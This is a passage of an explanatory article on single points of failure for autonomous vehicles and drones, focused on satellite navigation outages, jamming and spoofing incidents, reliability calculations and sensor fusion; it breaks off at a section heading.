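# Single points of failure behind autonomous vehicles and drones: satellite navigation, communications, power and chips

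## What a single point of failure is and how to find one

Autonomous vehicles are cars, aircraft and boats that steer themselves for all or part of a journey. Each carries its own sensors and computer but also depends on outside systems. A robotaxi (a driverless passenger car in a fleet) takes its position partly from satellites, exchanges data with its operator over the mobile phone network, charges from the public grid and runs on chips from a few factories. Drones and robot boats have much the same needs. Hospitals, banks and power companies use many of the same services, so one fault can affect both the vehicles and the people who would have to manage without them on the same day.

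A part is a single point of failure if losing it stops the whole system because nothing else can do its job in time. For example, a spare wheel in the boot is a backup for a driver who can stop, but it doesn't help in the second after a tyre bursts.

Adding a backup does not always remove a single point of failure, because one event can disable both the original part and its backup. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, defines such common-cause failures as multiple failures "from shared root causes". On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike stopped Windows computers in hospitals, airlines and banks around the world. A second Windows server could protect a hospital against a broken disk, but not against the update. GPS World, a trade magazine, has compared the episode with dependence on satellite navigation. NASA's *HR-31*, a page of guidance on spacecraft that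 must survive any single failure, says that identical spares can all fail under unforeseen conditions, while a spare of a different design can be very effective.

A safe fallback is what a vehicle does by itself when it loses a service, such as pulling over, landing or returning. Road vehicle engineers use the term "minimal risk condition". In J3016, the driving automation standard from the engineering society SAE, this is roughly where a car stops, and what it does while stopped, when a trip cannot or should not go on (Stanford Center for Internet and Society, 2022). Where and how a vehicle should stop depends on the road and the fault. *Minimal risk condition*, a definition from the British standards body BSI, gives two examples. A car on a highway with a minor sensor fault may pull onto the hard shoulder with its hazard lights on, while a slow city shuttle with a damaged forward laser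 scanner might have to halt at once.

A fallback protects the people around one vehicle but does not restore the service. It can also have dependencies of its own. For example, a drone that flies home when it loses its radio link still needs to know where it is. One robotaxi stopped at the kerb is a nuisance, but when many stop at once, as in San Francisco and Wuhan, the fallback itself causes a larger problem.

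### When a failure becomes civilisational

Most single points of failure matter only to one owner. A failure disrupts a society, rather than a company or a street, only if it affects many users, they have no quick substitute, and recovery is slow. Any one of these alone is usually bearable. When a popular map service goes down for an afternoon, millions of people can use another one. An island that loses its only ferry for a month has a serious problem, but the harm is largely limited to the island.

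None of the tests has a sharp threshold. How "quick" a substitute must be depends on how soon users feel the loss, which varies widely for an autonomous vehicle.

| What the vehicle needs | What it is for | How soon a loss shows |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Following a route, staying out of forbidden areas | Seconds for a drone with only a satellite receiver; longer with cameras, maps or motion sensors |
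| Data link | Commands, traffic information, answers from remote staff | Seconds under direct remote control; minutes or more for a car that only sometimes needs an answer |
| Energy | Charging or refuelling | Minutes for a drone low on battery; hours to days for cars after chargers lose power |
| Time | Keeping radio networks and sensors in step | At once with the cheapest clocks; hours to months with better ones |
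| Spare parts | Repairs and new vehicles | Weeks to months |

Many networks set their clocks by satellite. If the signal is lost, a crystal clock in a temperature-controlled oven can keep accurate enough time for some hours, and a rubidium atomic clock for days to months, but the cheapest crystal clocks cannot keep accurate enough time without the signal. These figures come from the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Global Navigation Space Systems* (2011), a British study of what depends on satellite signals.

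Some of the five supplies in the table depend on each other or share a source. Position and precise time often come from the same satellites. Mobile networks, which carry the data link, may use satellite time and certainly use mains electricity. A vehicle's designer can therefore count several backups that all depend on the same source.

### Parts in series and in parallel

Reliability engineers put numbers on this with two formulas. Let A be a part's availability, the fraction of time it works. Parts are in series when the system needs all of them, and in parallel when any one will do. If they fail independently:

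Series: A = A₁ × A₂ × … × Aₙ

Parallel: A = 1 − (1 − A₁) × (1 − A₂) × … × (1 − Aₙ)

A series system, which fails if any one of its parts fails, is less reliable than each part alone. A vehicle that needs five services, each available 99.9% of the time, has all five only 99.5% of the time. That is about 44 hours of downtime a year, compared with just under nine for each service.

By comparison, parallel systems can have very little downtime. If a vehicle has two data links that fail independently and are each down 0.1% of the time, both are down for 0.001 × 0.001, or one millionth, of the time. That leaves the vehicle without a link for about 32 seconds a year.

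Now suppose that a tenth of each link's failures affect both links, perhaps because the two masts share a power supply. The shared failures take out both links for 0.1 × 0.001 of the time, or about 52.5 minutes a year. The independent failures overlap for (0.9 × 0.001)² of the time, which adds about 26 seconds. The total is about 53 minutes, roughly a hundred times the first answer, even though each link is as reliable as before.

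A third link of the same kind would hardly help. If failures were independent, it would cut the 32 seconds to about three hundredths of a second, but if the shared tenth disables all three links, the total stays near 53 minutes. Halving the shared fraction would save 26 minutes. At least once there are two links, money is therefore better spent on separating them than on adding more.

The figure of one tenth is an assumption, and it is the hardest number in the calculation to estimate because shared failures are rare and few records of them exist. The yearly average also doesn't show how long each outage lasts, which matters when recovery is slow. An average of 53 minutes a year could be one outage of nearly nine hours every ten years.

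### How analysts look for hidden dependencies

Fault trees are the most formal method. The analyst starts from an undesired event and works backwards to its causes, as described in NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002). Causes join at OR gates, where any one of them is enough, and at AND gates, where all of them must occur.

Say the undesired event is "the robotaxi has no data link", and the car has two. Link 1 fails if its modem breaks (M₁) or its mast loses power (P). Link 2 fails if its own modem breaks (M₂) or its mast loses power, and both masts draw on one substation, so P is the same event. The tree then reduces by ordinary logic:

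(M₁ or P) and (M₂ or P) = P or (M₁ and M₂)

The right-hand side lists the "minimal cut sets", the smallest combinations of events that cause the failure. One is both modems breaking. The other contains only P, and an event that forms a minimal cut set by itself is a single point of failure.

A tree can miss a shared dependency because it contains only what somebody put into it. If one network's engineers write down "supply A" and the other's write "supply B", and neither team knows that both cables lead to one substation, P is left out of the result and the two links look independent. Nuclear analysts partly make up for this by adding common-cause events to the model. According to the IAEA, these events represent potentially significant dependencies whose mechanisms the model does not spell out. The shared tenth in the two-link example is an allowance of this kind, which corrects the total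 but does not identify the substation.

A fault tree also covers only the causes of the failure at its top. NASA's handbook compares it with forward-stepping methods, in which analysts start from a cause and follow the effects. If they started from the substation failure, they would find that the charging depot had lost power too, which a tree about data links would not show.

Dependency maps are broader but less precise. *What are dependencies and why should I care?*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), introduces them for towns and regions as a way to identify which services a community needs and what those services depend on. CISA supplies interview questions for each system's owners and operators, including what they could still provide during a disruption. The Virginia Department of Emergency Management recommends mapping across sectors so that planners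 can trace how a failure in one sector spreads to others.

Interviews with operators reveal only the dependencies they know about. The UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *GNSS* (2025) quotes Caitlin Durkovich, a former US national security official, as saying that users of services built on satellite navigation "are not all acutely aware of the risks". In 2011, the Royal Academy of Engineering found that nobody had oversight of everything that depended on satellite navigation, so nobody could reliably predict what a major disruption would do. It called the result "an accidental system with a single point of failure". Ambulance dispatch, ship navigation and phone networks had come to share this weakness through separate purchases rather than by design.

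The third method is to switch the service off and see what fails. In April 2008 the lighthouse authorities of the UK and Ireland, working with a defence laboratory, jammed GPS, the American satellite navigation system, around the ship *Pole Star* off the English coast. Jamming drowns a signal in radio noise so that receivers lose it. Over about ten minutes, alarms sounded from the position receivers, the system that broadcasts the ship's location, the gyrocompass calibration, the system that holds the ship in place and the emergency calling equipment. The electronic chart froze. Two extra receivers on board were designed to use corrections broadcast by a reference station on shore. They still picked up the station's signal, but the jamming had also cut the station off from the satellites, so it had no corrections to send.

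Army Technology, a defence trade outlet, reports that a similar test on the *Galatea* in 2009 disrupted satellite communications, the distress system, the clocks and the radar. A paper exercise might have missed several of these effects, which is why real tests are so valuable.

Such trials can miss weaknesses. The *Pole Star* crew knew what was coming and could silence each alarm calmly, but a crew on a night watch in fog might not. The tests are also local and short. The Royal Academy of Engineering suggested official jamming trials lasting a few hours, with warnings, but a telecom network on rubidium clocks could pass a trial of that length and still fail in the second week of a real outage. The Academy also suggested that each service write down its plan for outages of ten minutes, two hours, five days and a month, which partly addresses this problem.

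### Is GPS a single point of failure?

In December 2021 Durkovich, then at the US National Security Council, called GPS "still a significant single point of failure in our country", according to GPS World's *NSC director*. But GPS is one of four global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), alongside Europe's Galileo, Russia's GLONASS and China's BeiDou, and many receivers use several. Whether the others can back up GPS depends on what has failed.

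A whole constellation, meaning all the satellites of one system, can be lost at once. In July 2019, Galileo's navigation and timing services went down for six days. The European GNSS Agency's *Galileo Initial Services have now been restored* (2019) traced the outage to an equipment malfunction on the ground that disrupted the calculation of time and orbits. Having two control centres did not prevent it. DLR (2019), the German aerospace centre, reported that the disruption affected both the Italian and the German one. Receivers that also used other constellations were unaffected, while Galileo-only receivers could not navigate, according to AIN's *Europe's Galileo GNSS Malfunction Was Major Incident* (2019). Galileo therefore had many users and was slow to recover, but most users had a quick substitute. It was still in a pilot phase, for use alongside other systems, so losing GPS would probably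 leave more equipment with no alternative.

A GLONASS failure on 1 April 2014 was a harsher test. All the system's satellites began to broadcast wrong data about their positions, with errors of up to 200 kilometres in each coordinate, and the last satellite returned to normal about ten hours later. Receivers that also used GPS should have discarded the bad data and carried on, but many did not. Blume, Berglund and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of the April 1st, 2014 GLONASS Outage on GNSS Receivers*, report that most of the 79 GLONASS-capable receivers in a New Zealand network stopped tracking altogether, and conclude that using several constellations "hindered rather than helped".

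A second satellite constellation is a real backup if the receiver's software can tell which constellation is wrong. *The System*, by Beutler, Dach and colleagues, reports that over 60% of more than 200 combined GPS and GLONASS receivers in an international network tracked the satellites normally. In a separate network around Switzerland, however, about 40% of some 60 receivers lost both constellations together, and staff had to reset them by hand the next morning. These were fixed monitoring stations, so the percentages may not carry over to cars or drones. *GLONASS Suffers Temporary Systemwide Outage; Multi-GNSS Receiver Overcomes Problem*, in Inside GNSS, describes a smartphone receiver that compared several constellations and rejected the false data, though the test results came from the chip's manufacturer.

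Other satellite systems are little help against local interference, because they all transmit in the same part of the radio spectrum. The main civilian signals of GPS and Galileo even share one frequency. Ingenia's *Global Navigation Satellite Systems* concludes that the second source of position and time cannot be another satellite system, since jamming or a solar storm could disrupt them all. For a drone inside a jammed area, satellite navigation as a whole is the single point of failure, however many constellations its receiver can use. But the interference covers a limited area, and the signals return when it stops. SpaceNews describes regional outages as more common than a simultaneous failure of all constellations, which it considers improbable.

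Only the improbable event, an extreme solar storm, could meet all three tests. The Royal Academy of Engineering put the chance of such a storm at roughly one in a hundred per year, with service reduced for many days. Durkovich's sentence would therefore be more accurate if it said "satellite navigation" instead of "GPS", and even then it would apply only to users who have no other source of position or time.

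Whether it holds for a country as a whole is more doubtful. Inside GNSS's *Washington View* notes that one estimate put the loss from an outage at less than 1.7% of GDP, which seems low for something officials describe in these terms, while granting that some consequences have no price. A national total also shows little about the effect on particular users, such as a drone that has to stay on the ground because it has no other way to find its position.

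## How satellite navigation works and how it fails

A satellite navigation receiver finds its position by timing signals from satellites, and sends nothing to them. Each GPS satellite orbits about 20,200 kilometres up, carries atomic clocks, and broadcasts the time its signal left along with data on its orbit. The signal takes between 67 and 86 milliseconds to reach the ground, depending on how high the satellite is in the sky. The receiver multiplies that delay by the speed of light to calculate its distance from the satellite.

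If all the clocks agreed, three satellites would be enough to fix a receiver's position. The distance to one satellite places the receiver somewhere on a sphere. Two spheres cross in a circle, and a third cuts the circle at two points, only one of which is normally near the Earth's surface. But the cheap quartz clock in a phone or drone does not agree exactly with the satellites' clocks. The satellites' signals travel at the speed of light, 299.8 metres per microsecond, so a receiver whose clock is one microsecond fast measures every satellite as about 300 metres too far away.

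Because of this error, engineers call the measured distance a pseudorange. For satellite number i it is:

ρᵢ = √((x − xᵢ)² + (y − yᵢ)² + (z − zᵢ)²) + c × b + εᵢ

The square root is the true distance between the receiver at (x, y, z) and the satellite at (xᵢ, yᵢ, zᵢ). The speed of light is c, the receiver's clock error is b, and εᵢ is the sum of the smaller errors from the atmosphere, the satellite's clock and its orbit data. The receiver has to find four unknowns, x, y, z and b, so it needs four equations, one from each of four satellites.

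A one-dimensional example shows how an extra measurement reveals the error in a receiver's clock. A straight road 30 kilometres long has a transmitter at each end, and a car is 10 kilometres from the left-hand end. If the car's clock is a microsecond fast, it measures distances of 10.3 and 20.3 kilometres. These add up to 0.6 kilometres more than the length of the road, so the clock error must have added 0.3 to each. Two measurements are enough to find one coordinate and the clock error, and finding three coordinates and the clock error takes four. The real equations contain square roots, so the receiver starts from a guess, treats the equations as linear near it, corrects the guess and repeats. It usually has an answer within a few rounds, and the same calculation also gives accurate time.

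A receiver can solve for its own clock error because that error is the same in every pseudorange. An error in one satellite's clock changes only that satellite's pseudorange, and some of the error ends up in the calculated position. A fifth satellite lets the receiver detect that the measurements disagree, and a sixth usually lets it identify the faulty measurement. Neither helps if all the signals are wrong in a consistent way.

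### A signal weaker than the noise

A GPS satellite transmits a few tens of watts, spread over the whole side of the Earth facing it. The GPS specification sets the minimum received power of the original civilian signal at −158.5 decibel-watts, or about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ watts. Natural electrical noise in the same frequency band is nearly sixty times stronger.

Receivers can still pick out the signal because its pattern is public. It consists of 1,023 pulses, repeated every millisecond. The receiver generates an identical copy, slides it along the incoming signal until the two match, and calculates the delay from the size of the shift. When it adds up all 1,023 matches, the signal accumulates while the noise mostly cancels, which improves the signal-to-noise ratio about a thousandfold. The signal goes from sixty times weaker than the noise to roughly seventeen times stronger, and adding up several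 repetitions strengthens it further.

A jammer has to overcome only this lead, and the jammer is much closer to the receiver than the satellites are. Received radio power falls with the square of the distance. A transmitter 20 kilometres away is about a thousand times closer than a GPS satellite, so each watt it sends towards the receiver arrives about a million times stronger.

Because the pattern is public, others can also imitate it. The US military has its own signal, M-code, which civilian cars and drones cannot use. According to *GPS Modernization* (2024), a report by GAO, the auditors of the US Congress, M-code resists jamming with more power over a wider range of frequencies and resists imitation with encryption.

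### Five kinds of failure

| Failure | Reach | Likely duration | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | A stretch of road to several hundred kilometres | As long as the transmitter is on | Newark airport, 2012 |
| Spoofing | Much the same as jamming | As long as the transmitter is on, plus recovery | Drones pushed off course near the Baltic |
| Satellite or ground control fault | All users of one constellation | Hours to days | Galileo, July 2019 |
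| Space weather | A region to half the planet or more | Minutes to days | Solar storm of May 2024 |
| Attack on the system itself | Up to a whole constellation | Hours to years | None on record for a navigation constellation |

Small jammers mostly disrupt other people's equipment by accident. In 2012 a driver in New Jersey carried one in his company truck, apparently to stop his employer from tracking him. It interfered with a satellite-based landing aid being tested at Newark airport, next to the motorway, and the US Federal Communications Commission later proposed a fine of almost $32,000. Military jammers reach much further. Near the edge of a jammed area, a receiver may give inaccurate positions before it stops giving any.

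Spoofing uses false signals to make a receiver report the wrong position or time. A jump of hundreds of kilometres is easy to notice, but a slow drift can pass for normal movement. *From the Baltic to the Black Sea* (2026), by the Ukrainian defence outlet Militarnyi, reports that Russian equipment in the Kaliningrad region jams and spoofs satellite navigation. Ukrainian attack drones that pick up the false signals can miscalculate their position and stray towards the Baltic states and Finland. The effects of spoofing can also continue after the false signals stop, because a wrong position or date may stay in other equipment, such as an airliner's terrain warning system, until someone resets it.

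Faults inside a constellation often start on the ground. Ground stations track the satellites, calculate their orbits and clock errors, and send up predictions for the satellites to broadcast. During the Galileo outage of July 2019, the satellites kept broadcasting old predictions, which became steadily less accurate. A satellite can also fail by itself. On 1 January 2004, the clock on one GPS satellite drifted for about three hours before controllers marked the satellite as unusable. By then, distances measured from it were wrong by 285 kilometres, which corresponds to a clock error of just under a thousandth of a second. Ground errors can also make the time wrong without affecting positions, as happened in January 2016, when GPS satellites broadcast a time correction that was wrong by 13 microseconds.

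Space weather acts on the signal's path. On its way down the signal crosses the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere, which delays it by an amount equivalent to

extra distance in metres = 40.3 × N / f²

where N is the number of free electrons in a column one metre square along the path, and f is the frequency in hertz. On a quiet day this adds a few metres at the main GPS frequency. A receiver that uses two frequencies can compare their delays and remove most of the error. A solar storm raises N, and also makes it vary sharply over short distances and times, which can cause receivers to lose satellites altogether.

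The geomagnetic storm of 10 May 2024 was the strongest in about twenty years, and it came during planting season in the American Midwest. Self-steering tractors place rows to within a few centimetres using corrections from a nearby base station. These corrections are reliable only when the tractor and the station receive signals through nearly the same ionosphere, and during the storm they did not. Many farmers stopped planting. A John Deere dealer warned customers who had carried on that, months later, their rows would not be where the guidance software showed them. Users who need accuracy of only a few metres, such as drivers navigating by phone, had much less trouble.

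No public record shows anyone disabling a navigation constellation by force or by hacking, so any estimate of how long the effects of such an attack would last is speculative. The nearest cases involve other satellites. In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile at an altitude of less than 500 kilometres, about a fortieth of the height of GPS. In February 2022 a cyberattack disabled tens of thousands of ground modems that used a Viasat communications satellite. *Global Positioning System (GPS) Enterprise*, from the Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E), described GPS as having 31 operational satellites and two control sites, a primary and an alternate. GPS can lose several satellites and still cover the world. If it lost its ground control, positions would become less accurate gradually, because the satellites store predictions in advance.

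### The interference record

Jamming and spoofing are by far the most frequent of these failures, though counts vary by source. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* cites a regional safety report in which ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, counted 36,253 events from January 2023 to September 2024, or 0.77 per thousand flights. Of these, 25,756 were jamming reports, up 58%, and 10,497 were spoofing reports, up 375%. The Middle East and Europe were affected most.

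EconoTimes also cites a workgroup's estimate that about 41,000 flights encountered spoofing between 15 July and 15 August 2024. That one-month estimate is about four times ICAO's spoofing count for 21 months. The two figures come from different datasets, but part of the gap is probably the difference between encounters and reports, since a crew that encounters spoofing on every trip may not report it each time. The growth rates need similar caution, because better reporting would raise the counts just as more interference would.

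The numbers for the United States are much smaller. *Military GPS Jamming Under Scrutiny In Fatal New Mexico Medevac Accident* (Walsh, 2026) cites figures from a pilots' association showing four reported disruptions in the continental US in 2020, 50 in 2024 and 40 in 2025.

Interference in northern Europe grew through 2026. Finland's border guard reported an increase in May. Militarnyi reported that in August Denmark recorded more and longer disruptions than ever before, and that the crew of the cargo ship *Saturn* had no GPS for about 24 hours between Gdańsk and southern Gotland. On 3 November, analysts mapped interference along almost all of NATO's eastern edge, from the Baltic to the Black Sea.

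Six days later, on 9 November, dozens of aircraft near Amsterdam's Schiphol airport lost GPS for about 20 minutes from 6 p.m., according to Gore-Langton's *Dozens of planes lose GPS near Schiphol in jamming attack* (2026). Seven had navigation problems while landing, and controllers guided them down safely. One KLM crew reported that both its GPS systems had failed. Air traffic control considered jamming plausible, according to Dagblad010's *Gps-signaal van tientallen vliegtuigen bij Schiphol verstoord* (2026). The data analyst John Wiseman traced the source to around sea level north of the island of Texel, where six Russian-flagged ships were sailing, three of them in a convoy with a naval escort.

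This suggests that the ships were responsible but does not prove it, and the Dutch digital infrastructure inspectorate is still investigating. RNTF, an American foundation that campaigns for backups to GPS, attributes the interference to Russian naval vessels in *Likely Russian Naval Jamming Hits Netherlands* (2026). It also calls the interference the first in memory so far west of Kaliningrad, but Gore-Langton counts it as the second large jamming attack on Dutch airspace in 2026.

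A longer episode began on 21 November around Stockholm and the Åland islands, and Swedish agencies gave different accounts of it. Andersen (2026), in *I Sverige registrerede man store mængder GPS-jamming i weekenden*, quotes the air navigation provider Luftfartsverket as saying that pilots had trouble in Finnish airspace near Åland but not over Stockholm's Arlanda airport. An official at the transport agency Transportstyrelsen said it was probably the first time the agency had seen so much jamming over several days. The flight-tracking company Flightradar24 found that 40–50% of flights to and from Arlanda had experienced interference.

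Transportstyrelsen saw no sign of a solar storm or other natural cause, and would not blame a foreign state without evidence, InternetUA's *У Балтійському регіоні зафіксували масштабні збої GPS* (2026) reports. The disruption coincided with a drone attack on the Russian cargo ship *Sparta II* in the Gulf of Finland. *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* (Katola, 2026) cites an analyst who thinks the interference over Stockholm came from a ship that had switched off its tracker. Also during the November waves, a Finnair flight to Kuopio in Finland had to break off its approach, but landed on time from another direction.

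### How interference maps are made, and what they miss

Most public maps of interference use ADS-B, the radio messages in which aircraft broadcast their position. Each message includes a rating of how accurate that position is. When jamming degrades GPS, the rating drops, and volunteers' receivers on the ground pick up the change. Wiseman's website, GPSJAM, divides the world into hexagons and colours each one by the share of aircraft that reported poor accuracy during the day. Katola explains that red areas on the map for 22 November are those where more than 10% of aircraft reported poor accuracy.

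The method is cheap and covers much of the world, but it only detects interference that affects aircraft. A jammer behind a hill may affect every plane overhead but no cars in the next valley, while a weak jammer in a car park may stop nearby drones without affecting any airliners. The map has little or no data where few aircraft fly. A daily map can also hide a 20-minute event at a busy airport, because most of the day's flights were normal.

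When spoofing makes an aircraft accept a false signal, the aircraft may broadcast a wrong position with a good accuracy rating. Analysts therefore can't rely on the rating and have to look for impossible tracks, such as a plane that jumps sideways. An aircraft that loses GPS completely may broadcast no usable position, so it drops out of the data during the interference analysts are trying to study.

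A coloured hexagon also shows where aircraft had trouble, not where the transmitter was. This may explain part of the Swedish disagreement, because a flight from Arlanda that lost GPS near Åland could count as an affected Arlanda flight even if reception over the airport was good. Analysts can sometimes narrow down the source by comparing which aircraft lost the signal at which heights, but even with an exact location at sea, they would need other evidence to identify the ship.

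### Why jamming aimed at drones reaches everyone else

Armed forces jam and spoof satellite signals largely to stop drones. A cheap attack drone, a delivery drone, a ship and an airliner can all use the same public signals on the same frequencies, so noise that disables one receiver also disables others nearby.

Jamming aimed at low-flying drones can disrupt airliners over a much wider area, because higher aircraft remain in the jammer's line of sight at greater distances. Radio waves at these frequencies travel in nearly straight lines, and the distance to the horizon is about √(2Rh), where R is the Earth's radius and h is the aircraft's height. A drone at 100 metres drops below the horizon of a ground-level jammer at about 36 kilometres, while an airliner at 11,000 metres stays in view to about 370 kilometres. The jamming is weaker at that distance but may still be enough to block reception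 of the faint satellite signal. Ships are also exposed, because there are no hills or buildings at sea to block the jamming. A civilian drone near the target is the most exposed, since it flies at the same height and receives almost the same noise.

GPS jamming may have contributed to a crash in New Mexico, though investigators have not yet determined the cause. Late on 13 May 2026, an air ambulance left Roswell for the mountain town of Ruidoso while the US military was jamming GPS from White Sands Missile Range. *NTSB* (Ryan, 2026) gives the timeline from the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report. At midnight the pilot told controllers that the plane had lost GPS and needed a heading. Three other aircraft also lost GPS. At about 12:08 a.m. the crew reported seeing Ruidoso and said they could continue visually. The plane then hit a mountainside at about 9,950 feet,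 killing all four people on board.

A controller had asked the military to stop jamming GPS, and it did. But once the crew said they would land by sight, controllers allowed the jamming to resume, according to ABC News' *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* (2026). The authorities had also warned pilots to expect the jamming. John Cox, a retired airline pilot, told the Associated Press, "The loss of GPS should not result in the loss of an airplane". He is right that a crew should have other ways to navigate, but one of those may have depended on a local air pressure reading. After losing GPS, the crew asked for an approach that uses radio beams from the ground. As Ryan notes, the published instrument approaches to that runway were not authorised without such a reading, and the pre-flight briefing listed the airport's automated weather station as out of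 service.

Lisa Dyer, who heads the GPS Innovation Alliance, an American industry group, argues that the tests at White Sands affect areas far beyond the range and need a larger one. She also says that the authorities have not always warned pilots (Vincent, 2026, *Director of GPS Innovation Alliance warns of risks to civilians*). Her group has asked the US government not to approve any equipment that jams or spoofs GPS for use against drones, according to RNTF's *GPS Innovation Alliance on US Government Jamming & Spoofing (Defense Scoop)* (2026).

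The military argues that drones have flown over its bases without permission and that troops must practise under the jamming they expect in war. A larger range and reliable warnings would meet part of Dyer's objection without ending the tests. Deciding whether to jam around cities and airports is harder, and depends on how well jamming still works. According to Vincent, the tests also examine how commercial drones navigate by themselves without GPS. If more hostile drones become able to do this, jamming will stop fewer of them, while other users will still lose the signal.

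### The end of OCX

The United States had also been trying for 16 years to replace the software that controls GPS, but the Pentagon cancelled the programme on 17 April 2026. The Next Generation Operational Control System (OCX) began with a contract to Raytheon in February 2010 and should have finished in early 2016, according to the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E. The Space Force accepted the system in July 2025 and began testing it with the satellites and other equipment.

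The U.S. Space Force's *USSF terminates program for the Global Positioning System Next Generation Operational Control* (2026) puts the cost of the cancelled programme at about $6.27 billion as of January 2026, including government testing. In 2024, GAO listed a total cost of $7.6 billion, which may include spending then still planned. Colonel Stephen Hobbs, whose unit operates GPS, said the tests had found problems that would "put current GPS military and civilian capabilities at risk". The Space Force will keep upgrading the existing control system, which dates from 2007.

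Nothing changed for ordinary users that day, and the cancellation may well have been the safer choice. Moving every satellite to new control software risks a common-cause failure, in which one defect affects the whole constellation.

The improvements planned for OCX are delayed. It was meant to calculate orbits more accurately, monitor the signals more closely, strengthen cyber defences and fully support the newer civilian signals. A later version was to control the next satellites, called GPS IIIF, and DOT&E reported that their first launch was planned for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. The old system now has to take on that work. In March 2025, DOT&E had specialists probe the old system's cyber defences to compare them with OCX's in a classified report, so outsiders cannot judge how large the security gap is.

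OCX would have done little against the jamming near Schiphol or Stockholm. Its main protection against jamming was full use of M-code, a military signal, and the stronger regional signal planned for GPS IIIF is also for military receivers. Civilian users will have to rely on better antennas, signals that receivers can authenticate, and positioning sources other than satellites.

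## How cars and drones find their position, and how far they rely on satellites

A vehicle that loses its satellite signal can usually keep track of its position for a while with its own sensors. Some sensors measure how far the vehicle has moved since its last known position. Others compare the surroundings with a stored map and give a new position each time. A car with both kinds may drive through a jammed area almost normally, while a small drone that can only measure its own movement may have to land within a minute or two.

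### Measuring movement

Inertial navigation uses sensors inside the vehicle that measure acceleration and rotation without any outside signal. A computer adds up the acceleration over time to get speed, and adds up the speed to get distance. A small constant error in the measured acceleration, which engineers call a bias, passes through both sums. After t seconds, a bias of b has caused:

speed error = b × t

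position error = ½ × b × t²

An accelerometer bias of 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of the pull of gravity, makes the estimated position wrong by 0.5 metres after 10 seconds, 18 metres after a minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten minutes. A sensor with this bias is good enough for a short tunnel but not for crossing a city.

Tilt can cause an error of the same size. An accelerometer cannot separate gravity from other acceleration, so if the computer's estimate of "level" is off by just 0.06 degrees, gravity adds a false 0.01 m/s² sideways or forwards. Gyroscopes keep track of the tilt, but they drift too. If a gyroscope drifts at a steady rate ω (in radians per second) and g is the acceleration of gravity, the tilt error grows with time and the position error grows with its cube:

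position error = g × ω × t³ / 6

A drift of 10 degrees an hour causes a position error of about 17 metres after one minute and 137 metres after two. Better instruments drift less, but they cost more and are often heavier.

Wheel sensors count rotations, and the car multiplies the count by the tyre's circumference to estimate how far it has travelled. The error grows with distance rather than time. If the stored circumference is 1% too large because the tyre has worn down, the estimated position is off by 10 metres after a kilometre. A heading error of one degree puts the estimate 17 metres to the side over the same distance. Wheels can also slip on ice or mud, which adds to the error.

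Wheel measurements and inertial calculations partly correct each other. When a car's wheels stop turning, its true speed is zero, so the computer can subtract any speed the inertial calculation still gives as an error. A drone in flight has no equivalent moment when its speed is known for certain. Near the ground, a downward-facing camera can help by tracking how the surface moves between pictures, but this works poorly in the dark or over water.

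The American robotaxi operator Waymo fits its cars with two inertial systems that check each other, and either can take over if the other develops a fault. This protects the car against a broken sensor but not against drift, which affects both systems.

### Matching the surroundings to a map

A lidar, or laser scanner, measures the distance to kerbs, walls and lamp posts around the car by sending out pulses of light and timing their echoes. The computer then shifts and turns this scan until it lines up with a stored three-dimensional map. The best fit gives the car's position and direction. Waymo (2016) reported that its cars could find their position to within 10 centimetres this way. The chip company NVIDIA notes that ordinary satellite navigation with a road map needs to be accurate only to within a few metres.

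The essay *Many different approaches to Robocar Mapping* explains that GPS and other tools still narrow the search, so the car doesn't have to compare its scan with the whole world. Once the car is moving, its previous position narrows the search almost as well, because a second later the car can't be more than a few tens of metres away. A satellite signal therefore matters most when the car starts up or has lost its place.

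The method only works where somebody has made a map. To cover a new area, Waymo (2020) had staff drive sensor-equipped cars down every street, then processed the scans to add information such as lane lines, speed limits and traffic lights. Roadworks can make a map out of date, and rain or fog can weaken the match. In a long, plain tunnel, the scan shows how far the car is from each wall but fits the map almost equally well at many points along the tunnel, so wheel sensors have to supply the distance travelled.

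Navigation by map also depends indirectly on satellites, because mapping vehicles usually use satellite positions to place their maps on the globe. Jamming does not damage a finished map, but it can delay the next update.

Cameras are a cheaper alternative. NVIDIA describes software that matches landmarks detected by mass-market sensors to a detailed map. Drones can compare pictures of the ground with stored aerial photographs, or measure their height above the ground and match the profile of hills and valleys to a height map. Neither method works over open water. Height matching also fails over flat land, and camera matching can fail in darkness, fog or fresh snow.

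### Combining the sensors

Sensor fusion combines several estimates and gives more weight to those with smaller expected errors. Suppose satellites put the car at x₁ with a typical error of σ₁, and the laser map puts it at x₂ with a typical error of σ₂. If the errors are independent and not biased in one direction, the best combined estimate is:

x = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

If the satellite error is 1 metre and the laser-map error is 0.1 metres, the satellite position has a weight of 1 and the laser position a weight of 100. A false signal that shifts the satellite position by 10 metres then moves the combined estimate by 10 × 1/101, or about 0.1 metres. If the laser error rises to 1 metre, perhaps in heavy rain, the weights are equal and the same false signal moves the estimate by 5 metres.

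The weights depend on the error each sensor reports, which may not be its true error. The best satellite receivers can reach centimetre accuracy with corrections from ground stations. If such a receiver picks up a false signal and still reports an error of 0.1 metres, it gets as much weight as a good laser match, and the estimate again moves by 5 metres.

Most research systems for self-driving cars do this weighting with a Kalman filter. Many times a second, the filter predicts the new position from the inertial sensors, then corrects the prediction with the satellite and laser positions. It also tracks the uncertainty in its position estimate and makes larger corrections when that uncertainty is larger.

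The filter usually tests each measurement before using it. A common test is:

test value = (measured − predicted)² / (σ²ₚ + σ²ₘ)

Here σₚ is the expected error of the prediction and σₘ is that of the measurement. Random errors alone push the value above 3.84 only about one time in twenty, so the filter rejects measurements above that level or gives them less weight. In the first example, a sudden 10-metre shift scores 10² / (0.1² + 1²), or 99. If the expected error of the prediction were 1 metre, the shift would still score 50. A real filter would discard a sudden jump of that size in either case. Gradual shifts are harder to detect because each new measurement differs only slightly from the prediction.

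### Can false signals mislead a fused system?

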